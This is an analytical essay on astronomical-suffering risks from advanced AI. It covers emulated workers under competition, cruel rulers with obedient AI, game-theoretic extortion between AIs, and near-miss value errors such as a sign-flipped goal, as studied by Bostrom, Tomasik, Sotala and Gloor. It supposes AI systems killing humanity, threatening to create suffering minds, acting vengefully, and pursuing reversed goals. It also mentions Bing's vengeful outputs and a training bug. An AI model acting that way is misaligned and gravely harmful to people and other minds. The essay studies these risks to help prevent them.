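Competition between agents can cause suffering that all of them would prefer to avoid. Each may have to choose between giving up some of its values and losing to rivals who give up theirs. Sotala and Gloor mention the blogger Scott Alexander's example of military spending. Almost everyone would be better off if every country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first.

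Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to digital workers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the blog Qualia Computing reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He imagines an economy of emulations (uploads) in which no singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order, sets the rules. Owners of capital run the emulations for profit. They can adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, so the workers' happiness depends on which moods are most productive.

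Bostrom doubts that surveys of people today are good evidence about how happy digital workers would be. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has helped people in most times and places, perhaps it would help digital workers too. But cheerfulness may have evolved because it showed other members of the group that a person was healthy, popular and likely to prosper. An employer might prefer a worker who was anxious about making mistakes and had no flights of fancy. To show how bad this could be, Bostrom describes someone gasping for air while running uphill on a treadmill, with no break until death 49 years later.

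He does not predict this, since he claims that nobody knows which mood would be most productive. Emulations need not fall ill or get hurt, and they could work in virtual palaces or on virtual beaches at little cost. If joyful eagerness turned out to be the most productive mood, their lives could be close to paradise.

If competition lasted, even a small advantage from making workers suffer would be enough to leave most workers suffering. Suppose two firms start with equal numbers of workers. One keeps its workers cheerful, and its workforce grows by 2 per cent a year. The other keeps its workers anxious, gets slightly more work out of them, and grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years, the anxious workers outnumber the cheerful ones by about 130 to 1. The owner of the kinder firm has done nothing wrong, and might even have run it at a loss out of conscience, but she employs less than 1 per cent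 of the workers.

Hanson is more optimistic. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a society of "ems", his word for emulations, who are poor and spend most of their time working. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or grime, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. He also argues that pain probably does not motivate workers well, since employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it today. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that employers avoid it because their workers would quit. People who could not quit have worked under the threat of pain or death, and Caplan thinks fear of execution was a powerful motive even for Stalin's nuclear scientists.

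Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He found that owners typically used pain to force people to do simple work they hated, such as rowing galleys, mining silver or picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs, where initiative and attention mattered, more often had some control over how they worked and kept some of the income, and their owners seldom inflicted pain. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks controlling most ems through pain would be inefficient. A commenter on the post added that, if workers earned only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to run, a monitoring system costing 0.1 per cent as much as a worker would use up the entire profit.

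In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reported that he had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that tortured slaves were the most productive in modern jobs. That evidence concerns humans, whose moods employers cannot edit directly. The owners in Bostrom's scenario could simply give workers an anxious temperament, so they would not need to monitor, threaten or punish them.

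Caplan's own view of ems also weakens his objection. He expects owners to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and to select strongly for docility. Such workers would give their owners little reason to torture them, but they could still be unhappy.

Hanson concedes that slaves under full control might do a few jobs more efficiently, if the law allowed it, because "the em world is big, with many corners", and that copies of one productive enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. These exceptions might not matter for a net suffering outcome, where the unhappy outnumber the happy, but an astronomical suffering outcome requires only that a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly. If one star supports 10^25 minds and one in a million of them does painful slave labour, 10^19 minds suffer, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. Slavery on that scale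 would be a catastrophe even if Hanson is entirely right about the typical worker.

This kind of competition requires several powerful agents to persist, but they need not be human. If rival AI systems killed all humans and kept competing, they could create miserable workers for the same reasons as rival human firms. Competition could also continue if humans survived, whether they or AI systems were in charge. If a single AI killed all humans and eliminated its rivals, competition would no longer cause suffering. A singleton that cared about suffering could also end the competition by setting minimum standards for everyone.

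Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely source of a singleton, but one that is indifferent to suffering could still build workers that suffer for its own purposes. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even a singleton on Earth might fear competition from alien civilisations, and might rush to build more powerful successors without being sure that they shared its goals.

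Without a singleton, the competitors could still agree on standards and enforce them. Bostrom recommends making sure that someone could intervene if things began to go badly. He also suggests letting workers choose death if their lives became permanently worse than nothing.

### Whether artificial minds could suffer

All of this assumes that artificial minds can feel. Caplan, by Hanson's account, does not think that robots can be conscious. If he is right, neither Bostrom's runner on the treadmill nor any other artificial mind in that economy would feel anything.

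The doubt is weakest for close copies of human brains. An emulation that reproduced everything a brain does would have the same memories, react to injury in the same way and say it was in pain. People who think feelings depend on what a brain does will probably accept that the emulation has them, but those who think feelings depend on living tissue may not. The same applies to the detailed human simulations in Bostrom's example of mind crime.

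The risk from suffering subroutines is much harder to judge because it depends on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler an algorithm can be and still suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create many sufferers by accident. If suffering requires something specific, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, suffering subroutines might be rare.

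Tomasik sees no sharp boundary between systems that suffer and systems that don't. He compares a simple learning agent to a boulder on a beach, which is a little like a chair and a little like a table without clearly being either. A boulder with a backrest would be more of a chair, and he thinks a program likewise fits the idea of suffering better as it gains more of the features that accompany suffering in us. But he admits that if trying to do something were enough to count as having a preference, we would have to worry about electrons, which repel one another and vastly outnumber computer programs.

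We cannot tell from today's AI systems whether machines can suffer. A language model has learned from what people write about their pain, so it could describe pain convincingly without feeling any. The punishments used in reinforcement learning are numbers that change how a system behaves, and lowering a number need not cause pain. These systems may still suffer, but complaints and punishments are much weaker evidence of suffering in a machine than in a human.

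Bostrom suggests that feelings might disappear as machines become more advanced. Pleasure and pain may be a legacy of our animal brains, and an artificial agent might work better with an explicit measure of how well each outcome serves its goals. Even if the first digital workers were conscious copies of humans, their owners might keep modifying them until they were no longer conscious. Bostrom thinks this could remove almost all value from the future, but it would also remove the suffering.

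### Whether suffering would be efficient

Evolution's use of pain is evidence that pain works, but evolution could only modify existing animals, while an AI could design agents from scratch. Hanson thinks plantation slaves plausibly produced more when their owners threatened them with pain. He also suggests that human pain signals are biologically maladaptive, since people can feel strong pain and still live long, productive lives and have children.

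Sotala and Gloor also discuss Ben West's argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". We farm animals in cruel conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, so if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same wish to save money would lead us to stop. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. West grants that efficiency could also lead to terrible outcomes, such as computer games full of sentient characters who exist for players to kill.

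Gains in efficiency have sometimes reduced suffering and sometimes increased it. Industrial methods made some forced labour unnecessary, but they also made factory farming possible. An argument that efficiency will eliminate suffering would have to hold for almost every job that an AI might want done, since rare exceptions could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Accidental happiness

If an indifferent AI could create suffering by accident, it could presumably create happiness by accident too. Althaus and Gloor accept this and mention "happy subroutines". They think the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

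One argument is that anybody who gives even somewhat more priority to preventing suffering than to creating happiness will probably conclude that the risks of a future shaped by an indifferent process outweigh its benefits. This argument concerns how much suffering matters, so it gives no reason to expect suffering to be more common.

Their other answer is that an indifferent process is more likely to produce a very bad arrangement of matter by accident than a very good one. They argue that what people value is complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements would be very good than very bad. Many people, for example, would not much care whether a mind came into existence for a few seconds of intense happiness, because the experience would be unconnected to any actual life.

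I find this only partly convincing as an argument about indifferent agents, since they would choose useful arrangements of matter rather than random ones, and Bostrom left open whether useful minds tend to be happy. The argument also depends on valuing happiness mainly as part of a life. Someone who thinks a few seconds of bliss is good in itself would count the happy arrangements differently.

Sotala and Gloor offer a psychological reason to expect an imbalance between suffering and happiness. On average, people never fully regain their earlier well-being after becoming disabled, losing a spouse or getting divorced, whereas the gain from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. But they also cite a study that found people in the slums of Calcutta more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. An AI that could design minds would not have to give them either tendency.

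Carl Shulman defends the opposite view in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagines computers that produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls "hedonium", and others that produce as much pain as possible, which he calls "dolorium". His default assumption is that hedonium yields as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium yields pain. Severe injury may hurt more than sex pleases, but that is because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it is likely to gain from one act of sex. Designers of artificial minds would not face that constraint.

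If he is right, a little benevolence could create more happiness than widespread indifference creates suffering. Suppose a civilisation spends 1 per cent of its energy on hedonium and half of it on unhappy workers, and that the workers produce only a thousandth as much feeling per unit of energy. The happiness would then be twenty times as great as the suffering. Even so, the number of unhappy workers could be astronomical.

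Shulman's argument does not apply to an indifferent AI that rules alone, because such an AI has no reason to make hedonium. Sotala and Gloor likewise conclude that the argument makes net suffering outcomes unlikely unless an uncompassionate singleton prevents anyone from creating optimised happiness. Competition might also prevent it. One of Shulman's commenters pointed out that agents who spend resources on bliss will tend to lose to agents who spend them on expansion. Dolorium would be rare for the same reason, so happiness and suffering in such a future would depend mostly on how its workers feel.

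Another commenter doubted the symmetry between pleasure and pain, arguing that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that it is easier to induce horrific pain than great pleasure. Shulman replied that this reflects how evolution wired animals, and that artificial minds need not work the same way. Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) draws on the view that we mainly act to satisfy needs and relieve discomfort. If so, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and it makes little sense to call the best pleasure and the worst suffering equally intense.

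Knutsson (2017) questions whether the comparison has a clear meaning. He asks the reader to imagine measuring fear in "fearons" and pride in "pridons", and then asking which takes more energy to produce. The question has no answer until someone says what one fearon is and how it compares with one pridon. He thinks pleasure and pain present the same difficulty. He adds that, even if the two kinds of computer produced equal amounts of feeling per unit of energy while running, the one that produced pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

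## Suffering that depends on cruelty, threats or nearly correct values

An indifferent AI that builds anxious workers only wants their work, and it would build painless workers instead if they took fewer resources. A torturer would not, because he wants his victims to suffer. An extortionist needs to threaten terrible suffering. An AI with almost the right values may care a great deal about how minds feel and still be disastrously wrong about it. These last three routes each require more than the survival of an indifferent AI, so each may be less likely, but the suffering could be far more intense.

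### Cruel rulers

Few people enjoy hurting others for its own sake, but some who do have ruled countries. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes how Hitler ordered that the men who had tried to kill him in 1944 be hanged with piano wire, and had the hangings filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch.

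Psychologists call the relevant traits the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own gain, narcissists crave admiration and exaggerate their importance, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists take pleasure in pain. These traits tend to occur together. Machiavellianism and narcissism often come with an obsession with power, so a sadist who also has those two traits may be more likely than other sadists to reach a position where he can do as he likes.

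Past dictators could hurt only people who already existed, and they needed soldiers, jailers and officials who might turn on them. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin as an immortal upload with an obedient AI. Such a ruler could take control of Earth and eventually the observable universe, with nobody left to restrain him, and if he could create minds, he could keep creating new victims.

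It is hard to establish how much a leader's character matters. Historians and journalists may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good, which would make malevolence seem more dangerous than it is. Political instability and extremist ideology may explain more of the atrocities than a leader's personality does. On the other hand, Althaus and Baumann mention rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and used it comparatively well. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad conditions, such as the risk of war, "fairly weak". It is also hard to keep malevolent people out of office, since a clever sadist can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire.

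### Punishment without end

A ruler who takes no pleasure in suffering may still inflict it on people he thinks deserve it. DiGiovanni points out that although hardly anyone wants everybody to suffer, many people think wrongdoers should suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. People have felt this way throughout history, so he expects the attitude to last unless someone argues against it.

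*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. Requiring all three excludes some people who misread a question. But survey answers have no consequences, and many of these respondents might recoil from actually creating a hell.

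One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people. Roughly 110 billion humans have ever lived, probably for less than 35 years each on average, so after about 50,000 years the prisoners would have spent more time in pain than all humans have spent alive. That would probably still fall far short of the historical benchmark, which includes the suffering of animals. To reach it, the hell would have to last much longer, or its rulers would have to create more people to put in it.

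The post defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, though it acknowledges that several of these classifications are debatable. Fanatics control only a small share of the world economy today, and their intolerance makes it hard for them to build coalitions. But they might not need to win, because in a world permanently divided among several powers, they could keep part of the universe and run it as they wished.

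Some writers hope that humanity will spend a long time thinking about its values before it does anything irreversible. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that this might not help with fanatics, whose ideologies reject revision, or with malevolent people who are content with being malevolent.

An AI might also develop cruel motives. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour a preference for harming others, much as evolution seems to have done in some humans, or that an AI could imitate vengeful people in its training data. His example of such imitation is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. A chatbot that writes like a vengeful person need not have a lasting wish for revenge, so this is weak evidence about the goals of a far more capable system. But if an AI did acquire such a wish, it could still be cruel after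 every human had died. An obedient AI might also keep carrying out a dead tyrant's instructions.

### A galaxy for everyone

Cruelty can also reach an astronomical scale without a tyrant. Sotala and Gloor consider a case in which the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living human control of a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty.

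Sadism's rarity no longer protects anyone under this scheme, because each sadist can act without anyone's permission. In a society where people share power, a tiny minority of sadists has to persuade, deceive or defeat everyone else. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. That is too few for one each, but equal shares would still come to more than a hundred million stars per person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million is a determined sadist, and that each of these 8,000 people devotes a single star to tormenting minds. At 10^25 minds per star, they could torment 8 × 10^28 minds.

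The owners might not think of themselves as cruel. The Romans watched gladiators for entertainment, some of whom were convicted criminals who the crowd may have thought deserved their punishment. Sotala and Gloor note that computer game players today often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game. If future opponents could suffer, the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

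The owner of a private galaxy who wants retribution would differ from a sadist in needing wrongdoers to punish, and the galaxy would contain none until somebody brought or created them. Retribution is therefore more dangerous in a government, which already has criminals and dissidents.

A superintelligence that divided the stars among people could also enforce a rule against torture, and most people would lose nothing by it. But someone would have to write that rule before the superintelligence is given control, and define torture well enough to cover minds unlike our own.

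### Making a threat and carrying it out

Extortion needs at least two powerful agents, and one of them has to care about suffering, but none of them has to enjoy it. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates great numbers of suffering minds to get its way in a conflict with someone who wants to prevent suffering.

In the invented example below, an agent named Raider wants resources that belong to Guardian, an agent who cares about suffering. Raider can threaten to create a vast number of minds in agony unless Guardian hands over the resources. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome is for each agent.

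| What happens | Raider | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Raider makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Raider makes a threat, Guardian pays | +10 | −10 |
| Raider makes a threat, Guardian refuses, Raider backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Raider makes a threat, Guardian refuses, Raider creates the suffering | −1 | −30 |

Creating the suffering lowers Raider's payoff by 1, because it uses energy and computers. If Guardian refuses, Raider does better by backing down. Guardian can work this out in advance and refuse, so Raider gains nothing by making the threat.

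Raider therefore needs a way to commit itself to carrying out the threat, perhaps by building a machine that will create the suffering automatically unless Guardian pays. Guardian must then choose between losing 10 by paying and losing 30 by refusing, so it pays. Raider profits from the threat, and no one suffers.

The suffering happens when Raider binds itself to a threat and Guardian refuses to give in. Perhaps some Guardians have sworn never to give in, and Raider cannot tell which. If *p* is the probability that Guardian gives in, Raider's expected gain from a binding threat is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. At *p* = 0.5 Raider expects to gain 4.5, so it makes the threat, and half the time the machine creates the suffering. More generally, if Raider gains *D* when Guardian gives in and loses *C* by carrying out the threat,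 the threat is worth making when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). A smaller *C* therefore makes it worthwhile to threaten Guardians who are less likely to give in.

Refusing to pay can therefore increase suffering. If every Guardian pays, no minds suffer. As more Guardians refuse, Raider carries out more of its threats, until ten in eleven refuse. Beyond that point, Raider expects to lose by making the threat, so it stops. A policy of never paying protects the potential victims only if nearly everybody adopts it and Raider knows that they have.

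### What makes threats more or less dangerous

A sadistic Raider would be worse. If it enjoyed creating the suffering, *C* would be negative, and it would carry out the threat without any machine to force it. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people are less reluctant than others to make threats. They cite a study in which Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy were all associated with "hard tactics" at work, such as threatening colleagues with punishment. This fits their view, though workplace threats are very different from interstellar extortion. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics overestimate their chances and refuse to compromise over what they hold sacred, so bargaining with them is more likely to fail. If a Raider believed that half of all Guardians would give in, but only one in twenty did, it would carry out 95 per cent of its threats.

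Conflict can also start without an extortionist. DiGiovanni notes that two AIs may have different but reasonable ideas of a fair bargain. Each might then threaten the other to get only what it considers its fair share.

DiGiovanni describes research on making such conflicts less likely. AIs might reveal facts about themselves that the other side would otherwise have to guess, or let one another inspect their programs. In the example, a Raider who could see which Guardians would give in would threaten only those. No minds would suffer, but those Guardians would still lose their resources.

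He also mentions *surrogate goals*, which change what an AI cares about so that threats do less damage. Suppose Guardian makes itself dislike metal plates with a certain pattern, and hates a trillion of them as much as it hates the agony. If the plates take no more resources to make, Raider may as well threaten to make them instead. Guardian gives in as often as before, but when it refuses, Raider makes plates rather than causing agony. This works only if Guardian would give in as readily to prevent plates as to prevent agony, since otherwise Raider will go back to threatening minds.

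If Guardian did not care about suffering, Raider would have nothing to threaten it with. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem for AI safety. They suggest giving an AI a *fallback goal*, a simple and modest aim that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. Even a goal as appealing as reducing suffering could backfire, because other superintelligences, if any existed, might create suffering in order to control the AI. Agents that care about suffering can also prevent a great deal of it, and it is an open question whether they prevent more than they add by attracting threats.

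These arguments assume that advanced AIs are rational agents that know their own goals. DiGiovanni argues that, to the extent that this is true, the known causes of conflict between rational humans would also apply to AIs. The table in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) includes scenarios in which misaligned AIs inflict suffering to enforce compliance or deter opponents, and in which artificial minds suffer as part of a strategy in a conflict, but it gives no probabilities. No one has observed two powerful AIs bargaining over the creation of suffering minds, so the argument rests on theory and evidence from human wars.

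### Nearly correct values

When an outside party makes a threat, it exploits an agent's concern for suffering. A *near miss* is an AI whose values are almost right, but with a flaw that leads it to produce great suffering. Sotala and Gloor call the resulting futures flawed realisations, a term they use more narrowly than Bostrom does, for cases where an AI gets human values mostly right and one thing badly wrong.

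In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to some equally odd concern, or might conclude from centuries of public executions that people value cruelty.

Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, gives two toy cases. In SignFlip, an AI is built to maximize *V*, a function that perfectly represents human values and scores every possible future. A cosmic ray flips the sign of *V*, so the AI seeks the future that *V* originally scored lowest and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can. Its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of minds with depression, anxiety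 or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the suffering to be much less dense here than in SignFlip, because the AI causes it by mistake.

A sign error, which reverses an AI's goal, does little harm unless the AI had something like human values. A paperclip maximiser with its goal reversed would only eliminate the few paperclips that would otherwise exist. But an AI that cares about preventing suffering contains a description of suffering, and a sign error could make it use that description to cause suffering.

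Wider compassion can make the result worse by leading an AI to create mentally ill cows that it would not have created if it had ignored cows. Tomasik very crudely estimates from neuron counts (about 85 billion in a human brain and 3 billion in a cow's) that a computer that can simulate one human could simulate 28 cows. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human should then find a universe of mentally ill cows worse than a universe of mentally ill humans.

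Which values are safest also depends on the mistake. After a sign flip, an AI that had cared only about happiness would try to eliminate it, and an empty universe would achieve that. An AI that had cared about reducing suffering would instead try to maximise suffering. But without a sign flip, an AI that cared only about happiness would want to fill the universe with minds. If it misunderstood happiness, as in MisconfiguredMinds, an AI that cared only about reducing suffering would have been safer.

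### Whether almost right is worse than completely wrong

AIs could be ranked by how closely their values match ours, from 0 for a paperclip maximiser to 1 for a perfect match. Near misses are impossible at 0, because nothing in the AI's goal refers to what people care about, and at 1, because the AI's values have no flaw. They are possible in between, so the risk of a near miss must rise from zero to at least one peak before returning to zero.

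Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax rates of zero and 100 per cent both raise no revenue. (His horizontal axis shows how much alignment research humanity does, which is not quite the same as how good the match is.) Such a curve must have a peak, but the argument does not establish where. The peak could be at 0.5 or at 0.999, there could be several, and all of them could be low. Closeness is also ambiguous, because an AI can be close to a perfect one in design but not in its effects. The AI in SignFlip differs from a perfect one by a single symbol, yet its behaviour is as far as possible from what people want.

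The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. Tomasik does not think near misses are obviously worse overall than complete failures. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of happiness might still understand that being eaten alive is dreadful, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating it if that were useful. A near miss might also misunderstand sentience and create very few minds that can feel.

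Whether a nearly aligned AI would create more suffering than a completely misaligned one therefore depends on the worst cases. In an invented example, a completely misaligned AI creates 20 units of suffering through its workers and simulations. A nearly aligned AI creates 5 units if nothing goes badly wrong and 10,000 if its goal is reversed. If reversal has a 1 per cent chance, the nearly aligned AI creates about 105 units in expectation, five times as much as the misaligned one. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it creates about 6 units, less than the misaligned one. The two create equal suffering in expectation when the chance of reversal is about 0.15 per cent, and nobody can estimate the true probability that precisely.

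Tomasik makes a similar calculation. If the future will by default contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, then teaching an AI to oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a sign flip could produce the whole amount. By this arithmetic, the teaching does more harm than good if the probability of a flip is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. It assumes that a flipped AI would achieve the maximum and that minds reasonably similar to ours would not stop it.

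The known cases are small. DiGiovanni reports that the AI company OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead. This shows that programmers can make such a mistake in real training code, but a single low-stakes case doesn't show how often they do, or whether the checks on a more powerful system would catch it. Tomasik's examples come from human life. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked about a fraudulent email, meant to call it "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to free them, and hunters now trap animals to sell to them.

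These examples show that a nearly correct instruction can be worse than none, but not that it usually is. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals has reduced more suffering than it has caused.

He also asks whether future humans' values might drift in the same way. He thinks this would be less dangerous because human brains are so alike that ordinary instincts, which an AI might lack, should prevent the worst changes. He finds it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as physics allows. But he adds that many Christians and Muslims have accepted eternal torture as part of divine justice, which is uncomfortably close to the answers in the fanaticism survey.

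### Keeping AI far from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes building AI so that no small error could turn it into something worse than an AI that kills everyone quickly and makes paperclips. He calls outcomes worse than that "hyperexistential". An AI that explicitly contains *V*, a representation of human values, does not meet this standard, because a single mistake could make it pursue −*V*. An extortionist could also use that representation to work out the most effective threat.

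One possible fix is to add a decoy term *W* to the AI's goal, so that the AI regards a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it as the worst thing in the world. If the sign of the goal flipped, the AI would cover the universe with this paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips, and extortionists would also threaten to make it. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. He expects the AI to notice that the paper is only ever likely to exist because its own goal mentions it, and so to leave *W* out of its successors' goals. Surrogate goals may have the same problem, although an AI that expects threats has a reason to keep one.

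He prefers that an early AI never contain a full description of human values, especially the part about which fates are worse than death. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. This restriction would rule out horrors without the AI needing a list of them. Reversing its goal would not point it towards torture, because nothing in the goal distinguishes torture from death. Sotala and Gloor add that this design would make the AI harder to extort.

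The drawback of this principle is that the AI must not learn human values in general, since whatever it needs to find the best future would also let it find the worst. People who train it from labelled examples should give death and fates worse than death the same label. Such an AI could not design a utopia. It would also have no preference between killing people and tormenting them if it had to choose, and it might fail to recognise that its own workers were suffering. The principle guards against suffering that an AI causes deliberately, but does not directly protect against suffering that it causes by accident.

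Yudkowsky thinks it is worth keeping an AI's design far from any that would torment everyone, which should be possible because there are so few of them. He argues that designs that would destroy the world can't be avoided in this way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. People can only try to prevent the error, as they do with a calculator that might print −34 for 17 + 17. Staying far from designs that would torment everyone may have looked easier in 2017, when he wrote, than it does for systems trained on huge quantities of human writing, which includes detailed accounts of what people dread. Knowing about torture is different from having a goal that refers to it, but the proposal asks for an AI that lacks the information altogether.

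### Doing what people intend

DiGiovanni claims that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing suffering risks. It isn't sufficient because an AI that does what its makers want could still lead to astronomical suffering. Such an AI might serve a dictator, or give everybody a private share of the stars. Well-meaning people could also use an aligned AI to spread wildlife, and the suffering of wild animals, through space.

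Avoiding astronomical suffering does not require alignment. An AI that killed everyone and covered the planets with unconscious machinery would be as misaligned as any, but nobody would suffer after the killing.

DiGiovanni also argues that preventing the worst outcomes may require only rough control over an AI, enough to keep it from being vengeful or bargaining recklessly, and that this may be easier than making it want everything people want. That is plausible, but it may not be much easier, because a developer who cannot tell what an AI wants may also be unable to tell whether it is vengeful.

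Leighton and Veldran put more weight on values than on control. They single out uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows society's present values, including indifference to farmed animals, and so makes that indifference permanent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* goes further and suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics with an obedient AI rather than from a misaligned one. Neither source gives a probability. DiGiovanni's claim is weaker and easier to defend, since possible cases are enough to support it. It leaves open whether alignment lowers the risk overall, just as seat belts save lives even though they are neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving a car crash.

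### Routes and outcomes

The table lists every route against the five outcomes. "Yes" means only that the route is possible under that outcome, whatever its probability. The table leaves out alien civilisations, which could be rivals or extortionists even if a single agent rules everything within reach of Earth. Several entries depend on how many powerful agents there are. The near-miss entry under human rule is conditional because people who remained in control could switch off a flawed AI if they noticed the flaw and cared about it.

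| Route | No powerful agent left | AI alone | Humans under AI | Humans in charge | Humans alive with advanced technology permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers that feel pain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated minds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competition | No | If several AIs compete | If several AIs compete | If several groups or AIs compete | No |
| Cruelty | No | If the AI is cruel or still obeys a dead tyrant | If the AI is cruel or lets people be cruel | Yes | No |
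| Threats | No | If there are several AIs and one cares about suffering | If there are several AIs and one cares about suffering | If there are rivals and one cares about suffering | No |
| Near misses | No | Yes | Yes | If the people in charge overlook or accept the flaw | No |
| Natural suffering | If many other planets have animals | If many other planets have animals and the AI leaves them alone | If many other planets have animals and the AI leaves them alone | If many other planets have animals and people leave them alone | If many other planets have animals |

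## Whether suffering and extinction are exclusive, independent or correlated

Astronomical suffering could still happen in several ways after every human has died, so it can occur in the same future as extinction. Four terms help to answer how likely the two are to occur together.

E stands for human extinction and S for astronomical suffering. The *disjunction* "E or S" is true if at least one of them happens. They are *mutually exclusive* if they cannot both happen, just as a die cannot land on 2 and 5 at once. They are *independent* if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other, as with the rolls of two dice. They are *positively correlated* if learning that one has happened would make the other more probable, and *negatively correlated* if it would make the other less probable.

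If two events exclude each other and each has some chance of happening, they cannot be independent, because learning that one has happened rules out the other.

In the late bus example, it rains on 20 days out of 100, and the bus is late on 10 of those 20. Suppose it is also late on 8 of the 80 dry days. Adding those 8 days to the 20 rainy days gives 28 days with rain, a late bus or both. Adding all 18 late days to the 20 rainy days would give 38, because it counts the 10 rainy days with a late bus twice.

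The same method works for E and S. Either humans die out, or they survive and astronomical suffering happens anyway. These two cases do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added:

P(E or S) = P(E) + P(not E) × P(S given not E)

Humanity will go extinct eventually, so E here means that every human dies before some chosen date, perhaps 2200. S has no deadline, because the suffering might come long after that date.

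### An invented example

The table gives each of the five outcomes an invented probability and an invented chance of astronomical suffering if that outcome happens. It leaves out natural suffering on other planets, so the chance of suffering is zero where no powerful agent is left.

| Outcome (all numbers invented) | Probability of the outcome | Chance of astronomical suffering in it | Probability of both |
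|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful agent left | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| AI alone | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Humans under AI | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Humans in charge | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Humans alive with advanced technology permanently lost | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All outcomes | 100% | | 8.5% |

Humans die out in the first two outcomes, which together have a probability of 20 per cent. Suffering occurs with extinction in 3 per cent of all futures, so its probability given extinction is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. Humans survive in the other 80 per cent of futures. Suffering occurs with survival in 5.5 per cent of all futures, so its probability given survival is 5.5 in 80, or about 6.9 per cent.

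By the formula, the probability of extinction or suffering is 20 per cent plus 80 per cent of 6.9 per cent, or 25.5 per cent. Adding the 20 per cent chance of extinction to the 8.5 per cent chance of suffering gives 28.5 per cent, which double-counts the futures in which an AI kills everyone and then creates suffering. Treating the two events as independent gives 26.8 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.915).

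In this example the correlation is positive, since suffering is more than twice as probable if humans die out as if they survive. Swapping the first two probabilities gives a 15 per cent chance that no powerful agent is left and a 5 per cent chance that AI is left alone. Extinction is as probable as before, but suffering now follows only 5 per cent of extinctions. This is below the 6.9 per cent for survival, so the correlation is now negative, although the probabilities for futures in which humans survive have not changed.

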